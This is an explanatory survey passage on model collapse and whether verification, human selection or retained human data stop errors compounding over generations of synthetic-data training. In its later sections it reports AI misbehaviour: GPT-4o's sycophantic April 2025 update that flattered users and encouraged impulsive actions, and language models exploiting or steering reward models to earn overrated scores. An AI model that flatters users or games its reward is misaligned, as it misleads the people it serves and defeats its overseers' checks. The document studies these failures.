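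3. The outside answers, including the wrong ones, join the accepted answers and all the earlier data, and the next model trains on the result.

They prove that the error rate can fall below any chosen level ε, as long as β is above zero. The number of rounds needed is at most about

log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

where α is the total weight given to the outside answers in each round and log is the natural logarithm. With β at 10%, a target error rate of 5% and α set equal to ε, this comes to 58 rounds. For 7,000 prompts, the proof also calls for about 170 attempts at each prompt in every round.

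This theorem allows a weak outside source, but it requires a verifier that judges every one of the model's answers correctly. The outside source must also get a share β of whichever prompts remain right, and these will increasingly be the hard ones. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption might fail, but argue that it becomes more plausible if people can rewrite nearly correct answers from an improving model instead of starting from nothing.

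They tested the method with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on school mathematics problems and short Python tasks. The table gives the model's accuracy on test problems.

| Training | Mathematics | Python |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| Five rounds on its own answers, unchecked | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Five rounds on its own correct answers | 37.1% | 32.0% |
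| Five rounds on its own correct answers plus outside answers | 44.6% | 32.8% |

This is the most direct evidence here that checking can make successive models improve instead of decline. In mathematics, the model's own correct answers worked as well as the human-written solutions. The outside answers added another 7.5 points in mathematics but hardly anything in Python.

The outside source, however, was another Gemma 2 2B model rather than a person. It had a fixed number of attempts, which it could concentrate on the problems it received. The researchers used the known answers to select its correct attempts, including a wrong one when none was correct. The extra gain in mathematics therefore came from an answer key and more attempts at hard problems.

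### Repeating the check and making it stricter

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, work out when repeated checking shrinks an inherited error by a roughly constant factor in each generation. They study linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The model generates answers by adding random noise to its predictions, and a perfect verifier accepts any answer within δ of the truth. The next model trains on the accepted answers.

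Noise in the model's answers helps because it gives the verifier a wider range to select from. Suppose the right answer is 10 and the model's answers average 12, with a standard deviation of 4. A verifier that accepts answers from 9 to 11 keeps about 17% of them, and the accepted answers average about 10.04, which reduces the error from 2 to 0.04. If the standard deviation were only 0.5, about 2% of the answers would pass, nearly all of them close to 11, and their average would be about 10.8.

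Write σ for the standard deviation of the noise. In the first case, the accepted answers keep about (δ/σ)²/3 of the original error, so they keep about (δ/σ)⁴/9 of its square. Sheen and Zhou's bound for a full sequence of models has the same form. After T generations, the expected squared error is at most

[2(δ/σ)⁴/9]^T × (initial squared error) + a remainder of order dδσ/m

where d is the number of weights in the model and m is the number of answers generated per round. The bound requires δ to be small enough relative to σ, a large enough m and an initial error no bigger than the noise. The inherited error then shrinks geometrically, and what remains is the sampling error that each generation adds. When the check is loose, progress can be very slow: removing a fixed proportion of the error takes a number of generations at least proportional to (δ/σ)².

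It might seem to follow that a stricter check is always better, but a stricter check also leaves fewer examples. This can hurt when developers update only some of a model's weights, a common way to save money, because errors in the frozen weights still affect every prediction. If s of the d weights are updated and the original model was trained on n real examples, then in one range of settings the variance from training on generated answers is of order

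sδσ/m + sσ(d − s)/(mnδ)

Tightening the check lowers the first term and raises the second. The two balance when δ is around √((d − s)/n), and making the check stricter than that increases this part of the error.

A strict verifier can also distort what the next model learns. When the current model's errors are large compared with its noise, the answers that pass come mostly from questions it already handles well. Meta's code filter had a similar effect on Llama 3 when it removed too many hard problems.

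Sheen and Zhou found the same pattern with real data. They fitted a model to 2,048 human ratings of how similar two sentences are, then accepted its noisy predictions for other pairs only if they fell close enough to the stored human scores. A moderate threshold worked best, whether they updated all the weights or half of them. When they held the number of accepted examples fixed, a tight threshold worked best, which suggests that much of the harm from a strict threshold comes from discarding data. Generating more predictions can make up for that loss, but it takes more computation.

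### The argument from frontier progress

Amin and colleagues note that synthetic data have played a growing part in training, and frontier models have kept improving over the same period. This would be hard to explain if errors built up regardless of what developers did. The continued improvement is therefore evidence against the gloomiest predictions of collapse, and it gives some support to the view that imperfect checks are good enough.

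It doesn't show that the checks are responsible, though, because developers have also used more computing power, better training methods and new human data. In their own review of earlier work, Feng and colleagues list four reasons why synthetic data can help: careful prompting, knowledge from stronger models, deliberate choice of which cases to cover, and external verifiers. NVIDIA, for instance, used other companies' models to write answers for Nemotron, which could have improved it even with little checking. The public also sees mainly the models developers chose to release, not the training runs that went wrong.

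A proper test would compare two sequences of models that differ only in whether a verifier checks the data. Amin and colleagues came close to this with a small model, but few developers could afford to do it with frontier models.

Such a test would also need human verifiers to settle whether human feedback can stop errors compounding. The verifiers in all these experiments were programs, language models or known answers. People had written some of the reference answers and scores, but nobody judged the models' outputs during training. The theorem applies to people only if their values of φ and ψ are good enough, and how often raters catch errors is a separate question.

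Developers could estimate how often raters accept correct and wrong answers by giving them a mixture of both from the current model. They would need to repeat this test as models improve, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time and raters accept 90% of its correct answers. If they also accept 30% of its wrong answers, 1.7% of the accepted answers will be wrong. If the mistakes become subtler and raters accept 60% of them, that share rises to 3.4%.

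## The view that repeated selection passes on the verifier's own errors

A verifier that removes more wrong answers than right ones can still do harm if developers use it round after round. The errors it accepts go into the training data, the next model produces more of them, and the verifier accepts them again. On this view, repeated selection gradually replaces the model's own errors with ones the verifier fails to catch.

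The breakdown point is calculated for a single round of selection in which the verifier's mistakes are independent. It doesn't rule out the possibility that repeated selection passes on verifier bias, a systematic difference between what a verifier accepts and what is correct.

### The verifier's "knowledge center"

Yi, Liu and colleagues give a precise version of the argument in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Like Sheen and Zhou, they study linear regression. They fit the first model to real data and every later one to synthetic data that a verifier has accepted. Their verifier accepts answers close to its own estimate of the truth, whereas Sheen and Zhou's accepts answers close to the truth itself.

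Write θ* for the correct weights and θ_c for the verifier's own estimate of them, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". The verifier accepts an answer y to an input x if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where r and σ_c set how much disagreement it tolerates. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias. The proof assumes that this distance is no greater than r, so the verifier is never so misinformed that it rules out the correct weights.

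One round of filtering has two effects. A model fitted to a small sample can miss the truth in any direction, and discarding its least plausible answers pulls it back. But filtering also shifts the average model towards θ_c. The expected squared error after one round is therefore the sum of three parts:

- variance from generating a limited number of synthetic examples, which falls as the number rises
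- variance inherited from the first model, which filtering reduces
- the square of the bias that the verifier introduces, which extra synthetic examples don't remove

A round of selection helps when the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias. This is most likely when real data were scarce and the verifier is fairly accurate.

Over many rounds, the verifier's influence grows and that of the original data fades. Yi and colleagues prove that, for a suitable retraining procedure, the model after k rounds satisfies

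E‖θ̂_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ̂_0 − θ_c‖² + dσ² · Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1)/n_j

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k − 1. The left side is the model's expected squared distance from the verifier's center, not from the truth. On the right, the first term is the original model's distance, which shrinks by a factor of ρ² each round because ρ is between 0 and 1. The second term is the sampling noise from all the rounds, with older noise counting for less. Here d is the number of weights, σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, and n_j is the number of accepted examples in round j for each direction in which the weights can vary. If that number keeps growing without limit, both terms go to zero and the model ends up at θ_c.

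A stricter verifier changes how fast the model picks up the verifier's errors but not where the model ends up. In a 60-round simulation with a biased verifier, the model reached the wrong answer sooner when the verifier was stricter.

Yi and colleagues distinguish three cases, which a one-number example can illustrate. Say the right answer is 10, the first model answers 12, and each round halves the model's distance from the verifier's center. Ignoring sampling noise, the model's error is:

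| Round | Unbiased verifier (center at 10) | Mildly biased (center at 9) | Strongly biased (center at 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 2.38 |
| Eventually | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The unbiased verifier keeps improving the model. The mildly biased one improves it for two rounds, after which the model loses part of the gain. The strongly biased one leaves the model worse than it started, which Yi and colleagues define as collapse. But after one round, the two biased verifiers look equally good, and both look better than the unbiased one, so the result of one round can't show which verifier will do better in the long run.

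Yi and colleagues consider mild bias the most realistic case, since a perfectly unbiased verifier is unlikely to exist.

### Digits and news summaries

The researchers tested the theory on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. In each round, a verifier scored the generated images for realism, and the researchers kept the top 10% for each digit. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. The best generator reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. When they retrained without a verifier, image quality deteriorated badly.

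This is an impressive result for a generator that started with 500 images, but the strongest verifier had learned from all 60,000, and selection passed some of that learning on to the generator. Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and with the weaker ones quality stopped improving early or got worse. Even with the strongest verifier, quality eventually levelled off. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the first 500 images and to the verifier's tendency to reject the kinds of digit that were hard for the generator to produce.

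In a second test, they used SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, to summarise news articles. In each of 15 rounds, they kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with the reference summaries and retrained the model on them. Its scores rose over the early rounds and then held steady, while a model retrained on unfiltered summaries stayed near its starting score.

The news experiment extends Feng and colleagues' one-round test and suggests that the gains from selection can last. But the researchers again selected and graded summaries by the same word-overlap score, so the verifier had no bias by that measure. The evidence that bias can reverse the gains comes from the simulations and the weaker MNIST verifiers.

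### How a slight preference compounds

People often choose a favourite instead of accepting or rejecting each output. The image service Midjourney, for example, shows users four images and lets them pick one to enlarge. The enlarged images have gone into the public dataset JourneyDB. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) work out what happens when each model trains on choices like these.

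They assume that a person sees K outputs and picks output x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is its reward. This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two options. If K is very large, training on the chosen outputs gives

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the current model's outputs)

Here p_t(x) is the probability that the model produces x after t rounds. Each round multiplies that probability by e^r(x) and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. After t rounds,

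p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) · e^(t·r(x))

The exact solution to the RLHF objective has the same form, π_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/τ), with the penalty τ equal to 1/t. Ten rounds of selection therefore have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of 0.1, but without training a reward model. In RLHF, developers choose how strongly to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, but under repeated selection this penalty shrinks automatically with each round.

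Take a question to which 10% of a model's answers are false but appealing and the other 90% are correct. Suppose the false answer has a reward advantage of 0.5. In a direct comparison, raters would choose it about 62% of the time, a lean that a developer could easily miss. Each round multiplies its odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65:

odds after t rounds = (0.1/0.9) · e^(0.5t)

After 4 rounds, the false answer's share has risen from 10% to about 45%. After 10 rounds, it is about 94%.

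These figures assume that raters choose among many candidates, that their preferences stay the same, that developers add no real data, and that each model reproduces its training data exactly. With only two candidates per choice, the false answer spreads more slowly, reaching 22% after 4 rounds, 53% after 10 and 94% after 20. Large numbers of candidates are plausible, since Meta typically used its reward model to choose among 10 to 30 answers per prompt for Llama 3.

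Overall accuracy can rise during this process. For example, half of the first model's answers might be gibberish with a reward of 0, 45% correct with a reward of 2, and 5% false but appealing with a reward of 2.5. With many candidates per choice, selection quickly removes the gibberish, and the share of correct answers rises to 75% after one round and 76% after two. It then falls to 55% after four rounds and 6% after ten. A developer who checked accuracy after two rounds would see an improvement and have good reason to continue.

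### The loss of variety

Selection also narrows the range of outputs, even when none of them is wrong. Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of e^r by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r_max)

where r_max is the highest reward available. The average keeps rising as long as some outputs have higher rewards than others. Eventually every output has the maximum reward and the variance in reward is zero. Only the top-rated outputs survive, in the same proportions to one another as in the first model.

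If raters slightly prefer one way of explaining a diagnosis, repeated selection eliminates the other explanations, however good they are. Selection doesn't change the relative shares of two answers that raters like equally, so it doesn't filter out a wrong treaty date that raters can't tell from the right one.

The researchers illustrated this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 images, used a simulated rater to select 2,500, and retrained the generator on those. When the rater favoured images that a classifier labelled as airplanes, airplanes came to dominate the generator's output within ten rounds.

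The researchers then rewarded the classifier's confidence, whichever class it chose. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier's confidence was higher for some than others. Mixing in real images kept the classes roughly equal while allowing the average reward to rise.

### Hostile raters, linked models and changing tastes

Ferbach and colleagues consider one model and one fixed set of preferences. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), Wei and Zhang consider raters with other aims, imagining a company that pays people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. Here r stands for what genuine users want and r̃ for what the hostile raters reward. If e^r and e^r̃ have a positive covariance, meaning that they tend to be high for the same outputs, the model still improves for genuine users. If the covariance is negative, improvement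 is no longer guaranteed and the model may get worse. Adding real data doesn't restore the guarantee.

The same mathematics can describe honest raters with mistaken tastes, if r stands for correctness and r̃ for appeal. Selection then helps as long as the more appealing outputs tend to be the correct ones. This can change as the model improves, because the covariance between appeal and correctness depends on what the current model produces. In the gibberish example, the two were positively correlated at first. Once the gibberish was mostly gone, raters were mainly choosing between correct answers and false ones that appealed to them more.

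*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train partly on each other's outputs. For a single model, more selection by its own raters brings it closer to what they want. With two models, a change in the first alters the second, and the first then trains on the second's outputs. This feedback can outweigh the direct effect of selection.

In the worked example, selection pushes a text model one unit in the right direction, but feedback from an image model turns this into half a unit in the wrong direction. The example is less persuasive than it looks, because the two models would never settle at this equilibrium. With the numbers given, one eigenvalue of the feedback is about −1.6, so small departures from the equilibrium would grow with each round of retraining.

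Their experiment is better evidence. They trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, with simulated raters who preferred warm colours for one and cool colours for the other. They then raised the selected share of the warm model's training data from 50% to 60%. When at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, the extra selection made its images warmer, as intended. In one setting with a larger share from the cool model, the extra selection made them less warm.

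However, the two sets of raters wanted opposite things. Developers who all want correct answers should face less risk from one another's data. In a test with two small Qwen language models, one for summaries and one for paraphrases, each model's performance on its own task barely changed. That test was designed to study mismatched training texts, so it is only weak evidence about conflicting preferences between language models.

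Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the raters change too. After each round, the raters' preferences w move slightly towards what the new model produces:

w_(t+1) = (1 − β) · w_t + β · (average features of the new model's outputs)

Here β sets how quickly tastes adapt. The highest-rated output comes to dominate if preferences are fixed, but if they shift, almost any output can dominate with a large enough head start, because raters come to prefer whatever they see most. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". In a simulation that began with a preference for airplanes, the share of airplane images rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the initial preference was for cats, cat images came to dominate instead. Neither category dominated when 90% of each training set was real data.

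Shifting tastes probably weren't the main cause of this lock-in. The simulated raters adapted slowly, with β set at 0.01, and changing β mostly affected how fast their preferences moved. Ferbach and colleagues had already seen airplanes come to dominate with fixed preferences. But if real raters' tastes shift, their ratings become a less useful test, because people who have grown used to a model's errors may rate it highly.

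### Over-optimised reward models

Over-optimisation, in which a language model exploits the reward model's mistakes, is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements using models from the GPT-3 family. Because human labels would have cost too much, they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked the gold model's score.

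The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept improving. If D is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, the gold score R, measured from its starting level, followed these curves:

- R = D(α − βD) when they picked the best of n outputs
- R = D(α − β log D) when they used reinforcement learning

α reflects the initial gain, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it (this β is unrelated to the one for changing tastes). In the first formula, the gold score peaks at D = α/(2β), and the gain is gone by D = α/β. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the problem. In the reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the model moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may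 depend on their settings.

They also calculated what purely random error would do. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Selecting for a higher score then still improves the true score, by the fraction

Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(noise))

of the apparent gain. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Random error of this kind wastes effort but never makes the model worse. The decline in the gold score must therefore come from something else, such as systematic errors or noise with more extreme values than a bell curve allows.

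Those experiments kept each reward model fixed. In practice, developers often retrain the reward model on the language model's latest answers, so the language model can influence how its later answers are scored. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that the language model can then learn to produce poor answers that the reward model overrates, and that feedback on those answers can reinforce the reward model's mistakes. Their remedy penalises the language model for steering the reward model's later updates. They report that it prevented the problem in controlled simulations and in a training pipeline for Llama 3.2 1B.

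### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a bias of this kind when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

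The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes an earlier statement that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

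Before launching the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results with the old one. Those users seemed to like the update, and automated evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good too. But some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned with tone and style, so they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked it. The company went with the users' response and launched, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

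The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on much the same signal as the new reward. A model trained to earn users' approval should do well on a test of users' approval, even if it is worse in other ways. The expert testers relied less on that signal, but their concerns were too vague to outweigh the favourable test results. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

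One update can't show what happens over many generations. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The company then fixed the problem quickly, changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and starting to restore the previous version the next day. The theorems about repeated selection leave out this kind of intervention, in which people outside the loop notice a problem and stop it.

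### Changing the verifier between rounds

The predictions of steady decline depend on the same bias returning every round, and developers can change the verifier before that happens. In Ferbach and colleagues' model, what matters is the sum of a false answer's reward advantages over all the rounds:

odds after t rounds = (starting odds) · e^(a_1 + a_2 + … + a_t)

where a_1 is its advantage in the first round, a_2 in the second, and so on. In the earlier example, the false answer had an advantage of 0.5 every time and reached 94% after ten rounds. If a different verifier puts it at a disadvantage of 0.5 in four of the ten rounds, it reaches only 23%. Unrelated biases largely cancel out, but a shared one still adds up. An average advantage of just 0.1 also takes the false answer to 23% after ten rounds, and to 94% after fifty.

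Some experimental evidence supports changing the verifier. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, put a small language model through four rounds of RLHF. In each round, they collected new labels on the latest model's answers and trained a new reward model. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, although the gains shrank after the third and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

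Pooling the labels from every round worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the language model from its original fine-tuned version each round also helped, because models built on an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover. Meta did something similar with Llama 3, starting each round of fine-tuning from the pre-trained model.

Wolf and colleagues seem to contradict Gauthier and colleagues, who found that retraining could reinforce a reward model's errors. The source of the labels may explain part of the difference. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, a larger reward model supplied all the labels and its preferences counted as the truth, so fresh labels could expose the smaller models' mistakes. Human labels can also correct a reward model's errors in predicting what raters prefer, but not the raters' own biases. If people consistently prefer flattery, every new reward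 model trained on their labels will learn to reward it.

Another option is to use several verifiers at once, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) does with reward models. Developers can average the scores or, more cautiously, use the lowest one, which is high only if every model rates the answer highly. This helps most when the models make different mistakes. If they were all trained on the same labels, they may share errors, and even the lowest score can be too high.

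A change of verifier can also come too late. If the false answer keeps its advantage of 0.5 for 20 rounds, the correct answer's share falls to about 0.04%. A sample of 1,000 answers would then have about a two-in-three chance of containing no correct answer, in which case even a perfect verifier could not select one.

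## The view that retained human data matters more than checking

Even a perfect verifier can't select a correct answer that the model no longer gives, but the original human data may still contain it. Some researchers therefore think errors compound mainly because developers throw that data away. On this view, if developers keep the data, the error stays within limits even if no one checks the model's outputs.

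*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) distinguishes two ways of retaining data. Developers can keep a fixed stock of original data, whose share of the training set shrinks as generated data accumulate, or they can add outside data in every round so that its share never falls below a set level. A fixed stock gives more protection than one might expect.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

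Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with accumulating it. In their theoretical version, each linear regression model generates answers for the next by adding random noise to its own predictions. If the new answers replace the old ones, earlier work had shown that the nth model's expected squared error is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

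where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of weights and T is the number of examples per round. If the new answers join the old ones instead, the noise from round i enters a pool of i batches. Only 1/i of it reaches the model, or 1/i² once squared, so the error becomes

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's. In the middle column, developers discard the original data but generate a larger synthetic set each round to match the size of the accumulated pool.

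| Model | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch in each generation on simple children's stories. Replacing the data made the models worse at predicting held-out stories, while accumulating it left them as good or slightly better. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated human faces. Its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

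GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. Accumulation therefore preserved the original data regardless of its source, along with any mistakes it contained.

The theorem also assumes that each round's errors are random and independent. If every model's answers are instead biased in the same direction by an amount b, then by the same algebra the hundredth model is off by 99b if data are replaced and by about 4.2b if they accumulate. Accumulation puts a ceiling on random errors, but systematic errors still grow, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

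### When keeping the original data fails

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, extend the positive result well beyond linear regression. They start with n real examples, add n generated ones per round, and fit each model by maximum likelihood to all the data so far. With high probability, the error stays around 1/√n however many rounds pass, even as the real share of the data approaches zero. For this to hold, n has to grow only very slowly with the number of rounds.

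The proof requires the models to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the parameters produces only a small change in the outputs. Barzilai and Shamir construct a case without this condition in which the second model can fail even though half its training data are real. The first model is nearly perfect but has a tiny chance of producing a value outside the true range. If it produces one, the best fit to the combined data puts a very narrow spike on that value, and the second model is then far from the true distribution.

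They call their examples artificial and think neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately. That seems reasonable for the smoothness condition. But the proof also assumes that every change in the parameters alters the model's output distribution. Large networks usually have redundant parameters, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them.

### One data point from outside

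King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) announced a study in *Physical Review Letters* with partners in Norway and Italy. According to the announcement, a single data point from the outside world can prevent collapse, even if the model generates infinitely more data of its own.

*Lost in Retraining*, a preprint by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), gives the mathematics for exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models. A biased coin illustrates the result. Each model is a coin, and the share of heads in 100 flips becomes the next coin's probability of heads. This share stays the same on average, but in any one sequence it varies randomly from round to round. Eventually all 100 flips come up the same, and every later coin can produce only that side.

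If each round also includes one flip of the real coin, the model can still reach 100% heads, but it can't get stuck there, because the real coin will eventually come up tails. The "one data point" is therefore a new one each round.

Avoiding a permanent collapse is a low bar, however. With m outside points per round and a large number of generated ones, Jangjoo and colleagues show that the parameters θ settle into a long-run distribution proportional to

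e^(−2m · KL(q ‖ θ))

where q is the true distribution and KL measures how far the model is from it. For a fair coin and one real flip per round, this works out to a completely flat distribution. The model's probability of heads is as likely to be near 5% as near 50%. Keeping it typically within 5 percentage points of the truth takes about 50 real flips per round.

One real flip per round preserves rare events less well than common ones. If the real coin has a 1% chance of landing heads, the model's estimate of that chance is below 0.01% about 85% of the time.

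The announcement's claim that one point prevents collapse "in all cases" also overstates the result. According to the preprint, the benefit depends on the model and on where the outside data come from.

The result may not carry over to language models. A coin has one parameter, and every real flip helps estimate it, whereas one document has no bearing on most of what a language model has learned. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large networks operate in a very different regime, and their derivation has the same difficulty with redundant parameters as Barzilai and Shamir's. Collapse in this study also means a loss of variety, so the result doesn't apply to a model that writes varied text full of false claims. The team has seen similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and hopes to test larger networks.

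### How the share of real data sets the pace

How much real data a developer needs is a more practical question. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a loop in which all the old data stay in the pool and every new batch contains a fixed share α of real data. They prove that after t rounds the distance between the model and the truth is at most about

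constant × t^(−min(p, α))

where p describes how fast the same kind of model would learn from purely real data. (If p and α are equal, there is an extra logarithmic factor.)

The real share appears as an exponent because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool than the one before. In round t, the batch makes up about 1/t of the pool, and only a share α of the batch moves the model towards the truth. Each round therefore multiplies an inherited error by about 1 − α/t, and over many rounds these factors multiply to roughly t^(−α).

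When p = 0.5, a common rate in statistics, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds if 60% of each batch is real data, the same as with no synthetic data. It takes 16 times as many at 25% and 1,024 times as many at 10%. Learning never stops, but at low shares of real data the guaranteed error falls too slowly for the guarantee to be of much use.

Training may do better in practice than the theorem guarantees. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds, starting each round from the previous model. The variety of its output fell almost to zero when they used no real text. When 10% of the text in each round was real, variety held up and the model kept getting better at predicting real text it had not seen. The theorem doesn't directly cover this experiment because language models train on cross-entropy, an objective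 outside its assumptions.

A model can also get better at prediction without retaining more facts. Keisha and colleagues' model lost facts even when 75% of its training text was real, though its accuracy fell more slowly when the text covered the subject being tested. Retained data seem to protect accuracy on the subjects they cover, so a high overall share of real text does not guarantee accuracy on any particular subject.

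### What selection cannot bring back

The main argument against relying on checking alone is that checking can only select from what the generator still produces. Jangjoo and colleagues prove that, in a model with a separate parameter for every possible outcome, an outcome missing from one round's data never returns. Their proof covers retraining without a filter, but a filter can only remove outcomes, so it can't bring back a lost one.

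Suppose 3 of 10,000 accurate case notes describe a rare disease, and each model writes 10,000 new notes with the same frequencies as its training set. The chance that the disease has vanished from the notes is about 5% after one generation, 39% after five and 60% after ten. A verifier that accepts every accurate note doesn't change these odds, and one that rejects notes about the disease as implausible makes them worse. If developers keep the three original notes in every training set, each model has at least those three to learn from.

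A real language model might still describe the disease after a round without examples, using related text or what it learned in pre-training, so losses are less absolute than in the theory. But a developer who relies on this cannot tell from the accepted outputs which cases are missing. This is why Amin and colleagues' method adds outside answers even though it assumes a perfect checker.

### Checked answers to badly chosen questions

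Developers can both keep human data and check the generated answers. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) did both in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* and found that a poor choice of examples could still limit a model's improvement.

The researchers began with a human-written training set. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote new questions, and a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, checked and standardised the answers. The researchers added these examples to all the earlier data and restarted fine-tuning from the same base model, so errors could pass between rounds only through the data.

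Their own method, KITE, looks for skills the model often fails at and has the model write questions that target them. It then keeps the questions to which the model gives several plausible but different answers, since these are neither too easy nor too hard. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Training data | School mathematics | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.3% | 43.5% |
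| Human data only | 80.0% | 44.6% |
| Human data plus questions written from a few examples | 78.0% | 43.7% |
| Human data plus KITE questions | 81.1% | 45.2% |
| The same, without targeting weak skills | 76.2% | 43.2% |

In all five models that Luo and colleagues tested, adding checked examples to the human data gave worse results on average than using the human data alone, with both of the ordinary ways of generating questions. In the last row, performance on school mathematics even fell below that of the starting model. Wrong answers are unlikely to be the main reason, because KITE used the same checker and did well.

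Luo and colleagues think the choice of questions is to blame. Without guidance, a model tends to write questions about things it can already do. In their analysis of Llama 3 8B, training on such data improved skills that were already good, such as money and finance, and weakened algebra and scheduling, which were poorer to begin with. A language model assigned the skill labels and no expert checked them, so this breakdown is only suggestive.

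The differences are also small. KITE beat human data alone by an average of 0.7 to 1 percentage point, and some gaps on individual benchmarks are within the noise. Still, the experiment counts against the view that either checking or keeping human data is enough on its own. Generated examples with correct answers were less useful than human ones, and adding new examples did not always help even when the human data was kept.

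### Old data, new claims and an unlabelled web

Luo and colleagues point out that their training keeps all the human data, which by itself rules out severe collapse, so the important question is whether each model is better than the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' bound limits error but doesn't guarantee improvement. Under accumulation, their hundredth regression model is still 64% worse than the first. The models in Wang and colleagues' loop do improve, but only because new real data keep arriving.

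Old data also can't correct new claims. If regulators withdraw a drug in 2026, an archive from 2020 will still describe it as safe, and keeping that archive in every training set will reinforce the outdated advice. If a model invents a claim about an event after 2020, the archive contains nothing to contradict it.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the real data have a fixed bias, the models converge on the biased distribution as fast as they would otherwise have converged on the true one. If the bias in newly collected data fades at a rate t^(−q), the exponent in their bound becomes the smallest of p, q and α. The models can then recover from a biased start, but no faster than people improve the data.

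New human data are harder to identify than old. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, argue that developers must presume any large web crawl to contain an unknown amount of machine-written text. Their further claim that accumulation requires developers to tell real text from synthetic goes too far, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept everything. But a developer who wants to maintain a given share of real data needs some idea of the current share. If a crawl that seems to be 60% human is really 10% human, halving the guaranteed error in the earlier example takes 1,024 times as many rounds instead of four times as many.

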